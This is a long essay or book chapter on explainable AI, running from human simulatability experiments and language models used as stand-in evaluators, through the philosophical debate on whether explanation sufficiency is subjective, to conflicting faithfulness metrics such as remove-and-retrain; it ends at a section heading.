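Being able to predict a model's output doesn't guarantee better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with weighted sums, which are among the most readable models. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York, most of them with a model's help. The model had either two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some people could see its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. Except for one unusual apartment, everyone with a model got the same predicted prices, so any differences between these groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

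People who saw the two-input model with its weights were much better than the others at guessing its predictions, and the test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model without weights, even though everybody would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price. They did report slightly more confidence in it.

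The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because it gave every bathroom full value regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights could have worked out what had gone wrong, yet they corrected the price less than those who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations.

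Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The 2021 version of the paper suggests two reasons for the original difference. People who had just worked out the model's high price may have stuck close to it, and the weights may have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. In the last experiment, people did not have to guess the model's prediction first, but those who could see the weights still corrected the model less unless a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

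So seeing the weights isn't harmful in itself. A bank that uses a scorecard could ask its loan officers to form their own view of an application before they see the points. It should also keep the scorecard short, because people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, even though they had everything they needed to calculate them.

### When ratings and performance agree

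Ratings did track performance in a study at the Technical University of Dresden. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed participants only the 5 per cent of each photograph that one of two methods, Grad-CAM or XRAI, had picked out as most important to a network. Participants first saw a label, such as "lighthouse", and then decided whether the visible part matched it. The table gives the error rates of 24 people in the second experiment, where the wrong label was always a similar scene, and the average ratings from 32 people in the third.

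| Type of photograph | Errors, Grad-CAM | Errors, XRAI | Rating out of 10, Grad-CAM | Rating out of 10, XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 15.0% | 7.5% | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 6.0% | 16.2% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | 15.0% | 19.4% | 7.0 | 5.7 |

XRAI was better for objects and Grad-CAM for indoor scenes. The difference in errors for landscapes could be due to chance. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse and left out the top. XRAI favoured areas with clear edges, so in an office it might show a computer monitor that looked like a plain dark square. For a dining room, Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on the table, which identified the room.

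The ratings probably matched performance because both concerned something people could see. Müller and colleagues asked how well the visible part depicted its category, and anyone can tell whether a patch looks like a lighthouse. Hase and Bansal asked their students whether an explanation showed why the system reached its answer, which the students had no way to check. The Dresden results show which patches are informative to people, but not what people learned about how the network works, because someone can recognise a lighthouse from a patch without understanding the network.

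### Language models in place of readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers let a language model play the reader. The basic score is the same as in Hase and Bansal's tests:

score = (accuracy of the stand-in's predictions with explanations) − (accuracy without them)

Accuracy here means agreement with the network being explained. If the stand-in predicts 70 of the network's 100 answers with explanations and 66 without, the explanations score four points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate stand-in for each type of explanation and compares their scores. It justifies this method by citing a positive correlation between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. However, Hase and Bansal found no clear link of that kind, and Baer and colleagues found one mainly when the explanations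 were fully correct.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined how the stand-ins behave. They gave language models a description of a task, examples of a network's answers and explanations of those answers, then asked the models to predict the network's answers to new cases. The tasks included identifying people's occupations from short biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the network was wrong in half of the cases.

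Explanations made little difference. In several tasks, the stand-in agreed with the network more than 70 per cent of the time after seeing only the task and the names of the possible answers. A reader who always gave the right answer would agree only 50 per cent of the time, so the stand-in must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the network's mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. Explicitly asking the stand-in to imitate the network generally made its predictions worse.

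The explanations' content hardly mattered either. In a task whose possible answers included dentist, physician and surgeon, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as signs against that answer. Both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most when the possible answers were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance, perhaps because the stand-in could no longer rely on what it already knew.

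One remedy is to replace the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 0", so that the stand-in has to learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another loophole. They made a dummy explanation that only gives the name behind each label, for example that "Class 0" means "surgeon". It contains no information about how the network decides, yet it beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including such a dummy in every test, using more cases that the network gets wrong, and trying several language models. Of the four models they tested, three did slightly better with explanations and one did worse.

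These scores therefore show, at most, whether an explanation helps a particular language model, so they are weak evidence about people. A loan officer may overlook an odd application because she is busy reading weights, while a language model might not make that mistake, or might make others. The same caution applies to the scores for labels of sparse-autoencoder features, which were about as high in a large random network as in a trained one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) gives the prediction test to both people and language models. Researchers need more comparisons like that before they can use language models in place of people.

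### Why people differ

Much of the variation in these experiments comes from the method and the task. LIME helped with census records but hardly with film reviews, and which heatmap worked better in Dresden depended on the type of photograph. Expertise matters in some cases. Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less easily fooled by the rearranged charts. But in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, people with a master's degree or more reported about the same gain in understanding as people with less education. None of these studies measured what share of the variation came from the person, their expertise, the task or the method.

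The data from Baer and colleagues give an idea of how much people can differ when given the same explanation and task. If everyone who saw the fully correct heatmaps had been equally likely to predict each of the 20 curves correctly, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. The actual standard deviation was 24. Comparing the squares of these numbers shows that luck accounts for only about a fifth of the variance, and the rest reflects real differences between people. For heatmaps with 55 per cent overlap, luck alone would give a standard deviation of 11 points and the actual figure was 12.5, so luck explains most of the variation.

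This spread doesn't make understanding a matter of opinion. A participant who did no better than chance had failed to learn something that others learned from the same heatmaps. One person in the first Dresden experiment made errors on at least 40 per cent of the indoor scenes with three of the four kinds of image segment, while the others averaged under 4 per cent and none exceeded 15. His answers were wrong, although he may have needed more practice or a different explanation.

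Only ratings could reveal subjectivity in the strict sense, because two people can like different explanations without either being wrong. Hase and Bansal's students had similar training, but their ratings of a single method had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.1 on the seven-point scale. These figures, however, combine differences between students with differences between the explanations they rated. In the 2025 loan study, 12 people called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that they were hard to understand because the rules came without reasons. A rule can be easy to follow and still lack a reason, so the two groups may have been answering different questions rather than differing in taste.

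The Dresden ratings allow a better estimate because everyone rated the same image segments for the same purpose. Müller and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.87 for how ratings depended on the combination of method and photograph. This means that a pattern common to all participants accounted for 87 per cent of that variation, while personal departures from the pattern and noise made up the rest. The participants largely agreed, but the figure is based on averages over 20 photographs at a time, which hide disagreements about single images.

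None of these experiments has directly tested whether people with the same knowledge and purpose judge the same explanation differently. Such a test could use loan officers with the same training and job. Researchers would check that the officers can all predict the network's outputs equally well from an explanation, and tell them what it leaves out. They would then ask each officer, on several days, whether the explanation is sufficient for that job. If some officers consistently said yes and others consistently said no, their disagreement would be hard to attribute to ignorance, different purposes or passing moods.

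## Whether dependence on method, audience and purpose means subjectivity

Nobody has yet run that test on loan officers, so the case for subjectivity still rests mainly on an argument with three premises: an explanation suffices only if somebody understands it, each approach has its own form and stopping point, and there is no neutral standard for ranking the approaches. The premises are largely true, but it doesn't follow that sufficiency is subjective, because many things depend on a person or a purpose without being matters of opinion. For example, whether a ladder is long enough depends on what you want to reach, but you can still be wrong about it.

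### One refusal and several why-questions

In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The wording of the question rarely settles what the person wants to know, which also depends on a contrast (what might have happened instead) and a standard of relevance (the kind of fact that counts as an answer). "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam did rather than somebody else, or why he chose an apple rather than pie. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) applies this idea to people who want to know why a model judged them as it did.

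Suppose our refused applicant has a neighbour with the same income, job history and number of late payments, but debts of 6,000 instead of 18,000. The network put the neighbour's risk at 19 per cent, just below the bank's limit of 20, and the bank approved him.

| What she asks | A correct answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me? | With one late payment instead of three, your risk would have been 18 per cent. |
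| Why is my risk 31 per cent when a typical applicant's is 12? | Late payments add 11 points, debts 6 and income 2. |
| Why did the bank refuse me but approve my neighbour? | You owe 12,000 more. |
| Did the bank refuse me only because it used a network and not the scorecard? | No. The scorecard gives you nine points, and it refuses anyone with seven. |

Late payments are a good answer to the first question but a wrong answer to the one about the neighbour, who has just as many. The two questions differ only in their contrast, and anyone with access to the network can check the answer to each. A question can also have several correct answers. Owing 12,000 less would have got the applicant the loan too, as the neighbour's case shows. To find the smallest change that would have worked, she has to say how she compares a late payment with a sum of money.

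Räz doesn't think every request for an explanation has a contrast. The applicant may only want to know which data the bank used, and that is all she needs to know if her file includes somebody else's late payments. He also warns that a contrast can exclude what needs explaining. A bank that only tells people how their data would have to differ never has to say why it uses this network. Choosing the contrast therefore gives the bank some control over the question, but the facts still determine the answer.

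The standard of relevance is harder to defend. In 1987 Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that if the standard can be anything, any fact can explain any other. A bank could declare star signs relevant, and "because you are a Gemini" would become an explanation. Räz therefore accepts a mostly harmless kind of context dependence, in which the situation can determine what somebody is asking, but rejects a radical kind, in which it can also determine what counts as an adequate answer. An explanation could then become adequate because the applicant is in a good mood. He points out that the radical kind can't be right for a question such as which similar applicants the network would have approved. People may measure similarity differently, but any adequate answer has to use facts about where the network's decisions change.

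### Explaining and being understood

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation is sufficient only if somebody understands it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts the theory that an explanation is the correct answer to a question with the theory that it is a good answer for a particular person to give to a particular audience. The paper argues for the audience theory in AI, on the grounds that explanations users can't understand are pointless, but acknowledges that the theory then has to be made "reasonably non-subjective". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, goes further and holds that whether an explanation is clear depends completely on the audience. Its definition of explainable AI begins "Given an audience".

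Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, distinguish between explaining and being understood. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Its answer for an image can be deduced from a list of its weights, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. According to a classic account of scientific explanation, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and observed facts, so this list explains the answer even if no radiologist could follow it. A bigger network needs a longer list, but the deduction is just as valid. Complexity reduces only understanding, which Erasmus and colleagues consider at least partly subjective because an engineer may understand something that a patient doesn't.

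On this view, interpreting a network means turning an explanation of it into a more understandable one. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. If a network outputs the absolute value of its input, a person who only uses positive inputs can replace that rule with "the output equals the input", which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this use of words rather stipulative. Computer scientists work hard at explainability, so they evidently don't think they already have it, and they want to understand a model rather than an explanation of one. The objection seems fair, and the law supports it. The Court of Justice has held that merely communicating an algorithm is not enough, so the bank can't satisfy the applicant by giving them 10,701 weights, whether or not the weights count as an explanation. The premise therefore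 still holds as a claim about what is sufficient.

The word "subjective" is ambiguous. Erasmus and colleagues call understanding subjective because it depends on features of the person, such as her psychology and training, but whether she understands is still a fact about her. They cite the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a scientist who understands a theory can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. Experimenters can test for abilities like this, as Baer and colleagues did. Beisbart and Räz recommend defining understanding by such abilities, because hindsight and overconfidence distort the feeling of understanding.

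*GFGE*, which describes interpretation as inherently subjective, is compatible with this. It defines interpretability relative to an observer, whose task and background knowledge affect what she finds meaningful, and it accepts that two people can take different meanings from the same display. But it also calls for a record of the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation, and it treats whether the recipient has understood as an empirical question. An applicant can give the display a meaning of her own and still be mistaken, for example by reading "debts: 6 points" as a promise about paying off her debts.

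### Understanding through simplification

Another worry is that people may understand a network only with the help of statements that aren't quite true. Páez (2020) accepts this in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. He argues that the field should start from what it means for somebody to understand a model, since otherwise its methods have no well-defined goal. He thinks explanations of many models cannot meet the usual requirement of being true, so he would relax it and ask which approximate model gives a particular group of people the best understanding. If the applicant learns roughly how the bank decides from a surrogate rule that mispredicts the decision for one person in ten, she has still learned something useful that she would not have learned from the full list of weights.

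Räz sees two threats to objectivity. One is letting each individual decide what counts as an explanation. The other is that an explanation people can understand has to leave things out, which makes it less true. He thinks neither threat can be avoided entirely.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that we could require explanations to be true while allowing that people can gain some understanding from simplified models. Somebody who knows where a simplified model is wrong needn't believe anything false. For example, the bank could give the applicant its surrogate rule along with the rule's error rate and the kinds of applicants it gets wrong.

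Räz points out that a simplified explanation misleads laypeople unless they are told what it leaves out, but telling them can bring back the overload that the simplification was meant to prevent. An expert could guide each applicant through the gaps, but this would cost much more. He also notes that warnings tend to disappear when later work reuses a simplified explanation. These difficulties affect how much of the truth a person can take in and what it costs to explain it, but the surrogate's error rate is the same for every reader.

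### Purposes and stopping points

Each approach does set its own form and stopping point. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests this is because researchers who disagree about methods are pursuing different ends, often without having spelled them out in enough detail. Since it is rational to choose means that suit one's ends, a method can be judged by how well it serves its end. Purpose therefore helps explain why people prefer different explanations and also gives them a reason to prefer one.

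The same reasoning applies to how much detail an explanation needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that someone who wants to make crude changes to a network can accept a coarser explanation than someone who wants to guarantee its behaviour. The applicant can stop once she knows which changes would get her the loan, but the engineer removing the influence of postcode has to find every route it takes. Either of them could later discover that they had stopped too early.

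An account of this kind can't determine which ends to pursue. The applicant may want grounds for a lawsuit while the bank wants to avoid one, and a different explanation would serve each. But this is a conflict of interests, and people can give reasons for resolving it one way or the other. When the Austrian mobile customer wanted to know about her credit assessment, the court decided what the company had to tell her rather than treating her wish and the company's as equally valid tastes.

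The philosopher Maya Krishnan draws a more radical conclusion from the importance of purposes. As Beisbart and Räz report, she argued in 2020 that we can describe the goals of interpretability, such as justifying a model or removing its biases, without mentioning interpretability, so we should pursue those goals directly. On her view, it matters much less whether "interpretable" has an objective meaning. For example, an auditor who suspects discrimination can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and count how often the decisions differ, without deciding what makes an explanation good.

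Beisbart and Räz think this is too hasty, because understanding may be valuable in itself and may also, like money, be a useful means to many ends. The comparison with money seems apt, since the auditor's pairs will reveal only the kind of discrimination she thought to test for, while someone who understood the network might notice a stand-in for sex that nobody had suspected. But Krishnan is right that interpretability may be unnecessary for a narrow goal that one can test directly.

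Beisbart and Räz suggest that people who claim a right to an explanation arguably want a justification, meaning the reasons that make the decision acceptable. The bank could describe exactly how its network calculated 31 per cent and still have no good reason for counting late payments so heavily. If the applicant found that explanation insufficient, her complaint would be about the decision, and a better description of the network wouldn't resolve it.

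### Without a neutral standard

No standard ranks the four answers in the table from best to worst, because they answer different questions, but each question has right and wrong answers. Beisbart and Räz make the same distinction for interpretability in general. They say that people weigh its aspects differently because they have different questions and priorities, but that whether an explanation has properly addressed a particular aspect is "a matter of objective fact".

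In his own chapter, Räz is a little more cautious about objectivity. He says that whether people can grasp a scientific explanation depends on the consensus of a scientific community, and that communities can disagree or be wrong. He hopes that researchers will eventually identify a limited set of reasonable questions about models, each with a limited set of acceptable answers, but he admits that nobody has yet.

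The argument for subjectivity fails at its last step. Explanations that answer different questions can't be ranked against each other, but it doesn't follow that none of those questions has a right answer. A relativist could repair the argument by showing that several explanations would still be equally good for people who agree on the question, the audience and the purpose. Realists about mechanistic interpretability can reply that the network itself contains the correct explanation.

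### One explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this kind of realism, but they also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and values. Even a method that seems purely data-driven involves theory. For example, choosing the TopK design for a sparse autoencoder commits the researcher to assuming that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Still, they think that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, whoever the interpreter is. The interpreter's concepts and goals affect only which faithful explanation will serve her best.

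They say that the ur-explanation is unique, and argue for this in an appendix by adapting the no-miracles argument, a well-known defence of scientific realism. According to that argument, scientific theories make surprisingly accurate predictions about things nobody has yet observed. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning first to the network and then to explanations of it. A successful network makes accurate predictions for new inputs, so its internal representations probably correspond to real things in the world. If a researcher's explanation of the network accurately predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent what she thinks they do, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if her explanation were nothing like the ur-explanation.

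This is a reasonable argument that explanations of networks can be true or false, and that good predictions are evidence of truth. But uniqueness comes up only in a single clause of the closing summary. The conclusion of the no-miracles argument is that a successful theory is approximately true, and several different theories can be approximately true of the same thing.

Ties between incompatible explanations would be a more serious problem. If two such explanations predict the network equally well, at least one of them has succeeded without being true, which would be a miracle according to the argument. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of candidate explanations that passed the standard tests on one tiny network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that their test is stricter, because it requires an explanation to match the activations closely at every layer. It would reject an explanation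 that treats a unit with three levels of activation as on or off. But they would need to show that only one candidate survives the stricter test, which they don't attempt in the appendix. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to establish faithfulness.

For any input, we can describe a network's behaviour by writing out every multiplication and addition that leads to the output, and this description is unique or nearly so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. They also say that it is usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. People want mechanistic interpretability to provide an algorithm in human concepts, and nobody has proven that such an algorithm is unique.

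People also might not be able to understand the ur-explanation if somebody found it, because a network might rely on concepts that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite, which they call explanatory optimism, and leave the arguments for it to future work. If the conjecture is false, some networks have a true explanation that no person could understand.

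### Fixing the question, the candidates and the error

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks makes similar mistakes, and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. To do so, a researcher has to specify three things:

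- μ, the questions that the explanation should answer, with a weight for each. They can include questions about interventions, such as what the network would output if we set a certain unit to zero.
- E, the set of admissible explanations, such as short rules, weighted sums or circuits.
- D, the measure of error, which says how bad it is for an explanation's answer to differ from the network's.

The overall error of a candidate explanation e is then

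L(e) = the average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the candidate in E with the smallest error L. It is identifiable if every other candidate with the same error differs from it only in ways the researcher decided in advance to ignore.

Suppose two one-line rules are candidate explanations of the bank's network, and each rule's error is the share of the bank's usual applicants for whom it wrongly predicts the network's decision. A rule about late payments gets 8 per cent of them wrong, and a rule about debts gets 15 per cent wrong. The rule about late payments is the better explanation, and anyone who counts the errors will reach the same result. Now suppose an auditor cares only about self-employed applicants, for whom the late-payments rule gets 30 per cent wrong and the debts rule gets 10 per cent wrong. She should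 use the debts rule. She and the bank don't disagree, because their best explanations differ only as a result of asking about different applicants.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network has no single correct explanation, and that no choice of μ, E and D is correct independently of a purpose. But it holds that once a researcher has fixed all three, finding the explanation becomes an "objective inference problem", whose solution depends only on the network and the task. This seems right, and purpose and audience affect the explanation through those three choices. The purpose determines which questions to include and how much each mistake matters, while the audience limits the candidates to forms it can read. The paper's framework excludes studies of what people understand, so we still need experiments on people to learn what those forms are.

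A well-defined task can also have a correct answer that doesn't support the researcher's claim. The paper gives an example with BERT, a language model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations in each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and it did much better than guessing in every layer. They then repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and they couldn't statistically distinguish the trained model from the random ones in any layer. The results correctly showed that the activations contained information about sentiment. But that information can survive a pass through random layers, so its presence wasn't evidence that BERT had learned to compute it.

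### When explanations still tie

Several candidate explanations can tie for the smallest error even after a researcher has fixed the questions, the set of candidates and the measure of error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. One is that the set of candidates is too flexible, so many explanations fit the same observations. The main remedy is to restrict the set. The other is that the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The main remedy in that case is to ask more questions, usually about interventions.

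The paper illustrates redundant pathways with a system small enough to check by hand. Let X be 1 if an applicant has more than two late payments and 0 otherwise. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the system refuses the applicant (outputs 1) if either unit is 1. We get four possible circuits by keeping both units, only A, only B, or neither, and setting any unit we don't keep to zero.

| Units in the circuit | Mistakes on ordinary applicants | Output when X = 0 and we set A to 1 | Output when X = 0 and we set B to 1 |
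|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Every applicant with X = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | None | 1 | 0 |
| B only | None | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | None | 1 | 1 |
| The full system | | 1 | 1 |

If we ask only about ordinary applicants, the circuits with only unit A, only unit B, and both units do equally well. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units, but no general preference for simplicity can decide between the other two, because swapping A and B changes nothing about the system. We can break the tie by also asking what happens when we set each unit to 1. The circuit with only B ignores a change to A, so it wrongly predicts an approval. Only the circuit with both units answers every question correctly.

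In this example, the realist gets a unique explanation only by asking enough questions. The paper makes the same point about realism in general. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, so she has as much reason as anyone to check whether other algorithms fit equally well.

It also shows that asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation unique. If at least one candidate answers every question correctly, removing questions never reduces the number of perfect candidates. Adding questions may reduce it, but it is hard to know which ones to add. We knew where the redundant pathways were in the two-unit system, but in a large network some pathways may matter only in certain contexts, and the paper describes finding the right interventions as an open problem. Until they are found, it recommends reporting all the tied explanations,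 which for the two-unit system means reporting that either unit is sufficient.

A tie of this kind doesn't make the choice between A and B a matter of opinion. An engineer who says unit A is responsible, when her evidence fits B equally well, claims more than she knows. If she must choose one, for example to decide which to examine first, she can pick at random. Some ties may remain after every possible intervention. A realist could still hold that one of the tied explanations is true, while others would say that the explanations differ only in wording. That philosophical dispute may never be settled, but neither side has to treat the answer as a personal preference.

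### Choosing what to ask

A researcher can still choose the questions, candidates and error measure so that a favourite explanation scores best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that its framework can't prevent this and asks only that researchers report their choices. If the bank considers only explanations that don't mention sex, the best of them won't mention sex. Anyone who can see the list of candidates will recognise that the bank assumed this rather than discovered it about its network.

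People can also criticise such choices for not serving their purpose. If the aim is to find out whether the bank discriminates against women, a set of questions that never varies the applicant's sex is a bad choice, and so is a measure that treats a wrongful refusal as a trivial mistake. These criticisms don't depend on the critic's taste, but they do depend on accepting the aim, which a bank that doesn't want to know wouldn't share.

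People who share a purpose can still prefer different explanations. Suppose two auditors with the same training are looking for discrimination. They have two surrogate trees, one with four leaves that matches the network's decisions for 92 per cent of applicants, and one with eight leaves that matches them for 95 per cent. Both auditors understand both trees and know where each differs from the network. If neither tree does the job better, but one auditor prefers the smaller tree and the other the more accurate one, their disagreement is subjective in the plain sense. They would still agree on the number of leaves, the error rates and which applicants each tree gets wrong.

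## How to compare explanation methods of different kinds

Anyone can compare the sizes of two surrogate trees by counting their leaves, but explanations of different kinds have no such common unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim raised this problem when they asked how to compare a model with few inputs to one with few stored examples. They proposed comparing what people can do with the explanations.

### Three levels of evaluation

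Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing the real job. For example, loan officers would judge real applications using each model's explanations, and researchers would count the mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest also measuring how much an explanation written by another person helps, as a baseline.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Such tests, which include the simulatability experiments, are cheaper because laypeople can take part.

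Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. It uses a formula, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this suits kinds of models that experiments on people have already validated. It can't settle the puzzle about inputs and stored examples, because each model has its own formula. At the other two levels of evaluation, both models get a score in the same unit, such as mistakes caught per hour.

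Doshi-Velez and Kim also imagined a table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. Patterns in the table might show which tasks have similar needs. For example, a nurse and a moderator of online posts both have to judge one case quickly, while a scientist may have days to study a model. They expected the reader's time and expertise to matter, as well as whether the reader needs a local or global explanation. But filling each cell would take an expensive experiment with people, and most of the tests that follow don't involve people.

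### Removing the important inputs

A common test of faithfulness removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the output falls. An explanation scores better if the output falls faster. The score depends on how the inputs are removed.

Take 3x₁ + x₂ at (0.1, 1) again, where the gradient ranks x₁ first and occlusion ranks x₂ first. Suppose a test scores each method by how much the output changes when its top-ranked input is changed. If the test sets that input to zero, the output falls by 0.3 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂, so occlusion scores higher. If the test instead raises the input by 0.01, the output rises by 0.03 for x₁ and by 0.01 for x₂, so the gradient scores higher. Each method does better on the test that makes the same kind of change as the method does.

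Han and colleagues found this split with unimportant inputs. They also found it when they altered the top-ranked inputs, and on FICO's records of home-equity borrowers. Their no-free-lunch theorem implies that we should expect no method to do best on every such test.

Tests can also conflict when they remove inputs in the same way. Suppose a network gives 60 risk points to anyone with many late payments, high debts, or both, and another 30 for a short job history. An applicant with all three problems gets 90 points. One explanation of her score names her late payments, and another names her short job history.

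| Explanation | Points if we keep only this input | Points if we remove only this input |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 60 | 90 |
| Short job history | 30 | 60 |

The sufficiency metric measures how high the score stays when only the explanation's inputs are kept, so late payments rank higher than job history. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when those inputs are removed. Job history ranks higher on this metric, because the high debts still add the full 60 points when the late payments are removed.

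*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It also proves that each can conflict with infidelity, a third metric that checks whether attribution scores predict changes in the output. The paper rewrites eight metrics in a common form and finds that they differ in what the explanation is assumed to claim, which altered inputs are used to check the claim, and how the results are combined. The bank's explanation, "late payments", could mean that the refusal depended on late payments or that late payments were enough for it. Only the second claim is true in the example, and we can't tell from the words alone which one the bank is making.

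Shanklin and colleagues argue that the metrics define different quantities, so more careful measurement won't make them agree, and people should choose the one that fits the explanation's use. Their argument is convincing for the eight metrics. But their framework admits only metrics based on a model's outputs, so it leaves out the dispute over whether a faithful explanation must also match the model's internal steps.

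### How far the metrics disagree in practice

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested the metrics on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Gradient × input ranked first when they painted the most important pixels the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

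They also removed the least important pixels first, in which case a good explanation should leave the output almost unchanged. This reversed the ranking of the methods, so the edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input came last. Part of the reason may be that gradient × input and SHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the network's answer. The test removed the most negative pixels first, even though they also affect the output.

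Rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in this study was 0.48. A method that ranks best on average may therefore be a poor choice for a particular image. The study used only one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues say it proves that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

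Later work has found similar problems. In *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, two of the faithfulness metrics showed no correlation with the others, while another had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied a network that detects lesions in breast scans. They covered important regions in black or white, or masked them inside the network so that it did not use them. The table gives the network's average confidence as more of the scan is covered or masked, so lower numbers are better.

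| Method | Black | White | Masked inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

The same two methods lead in every column of this table, and the gaps between them are small enough to be chance, so Poolpol and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. The larger problem is in the black column, where a random ranking does about as well as any method. The black they used was darker than anything in the test scans, so it probably disrupted the network's output wherever they put it.

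### Removing inputs and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed remove-and-retrain in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They delete from every image the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels held useful information, not that the network was unfamiliar with such images.

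On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a network was right 76.7 per cent of the time. Deleting 90 per cent of the pixels at random reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on the damaged images still reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the original fall came from the images being unlike those the first network had been trained on.

On this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the explanations of many noisy copies of an image, did far better.

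However, the retrained network differs from the one the method explained. Suppose late payments alone determine who defaults, but the bank's network relies mostly on postcode, so a correct explanation names postcode. Deleting postcode and retraining barely reduces accuracy, because the new network can learn to use late payments. A method that always names late payments, without examining the network, gets a perfect score.

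Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove with a similar example that an explanation can score better after losing all its information about the network. In practice, they found that blurring a finished heatmap improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. Blurring can't add information about the network, because the blurring program uses only the heatmap.

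The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28 per cent. Neither deletion uses knowledge of the network, but a rectangle can cover a whole bird. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two winning methods in their comparison tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted area may account for some of those methods' success.

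### Controls for any kind of explanation

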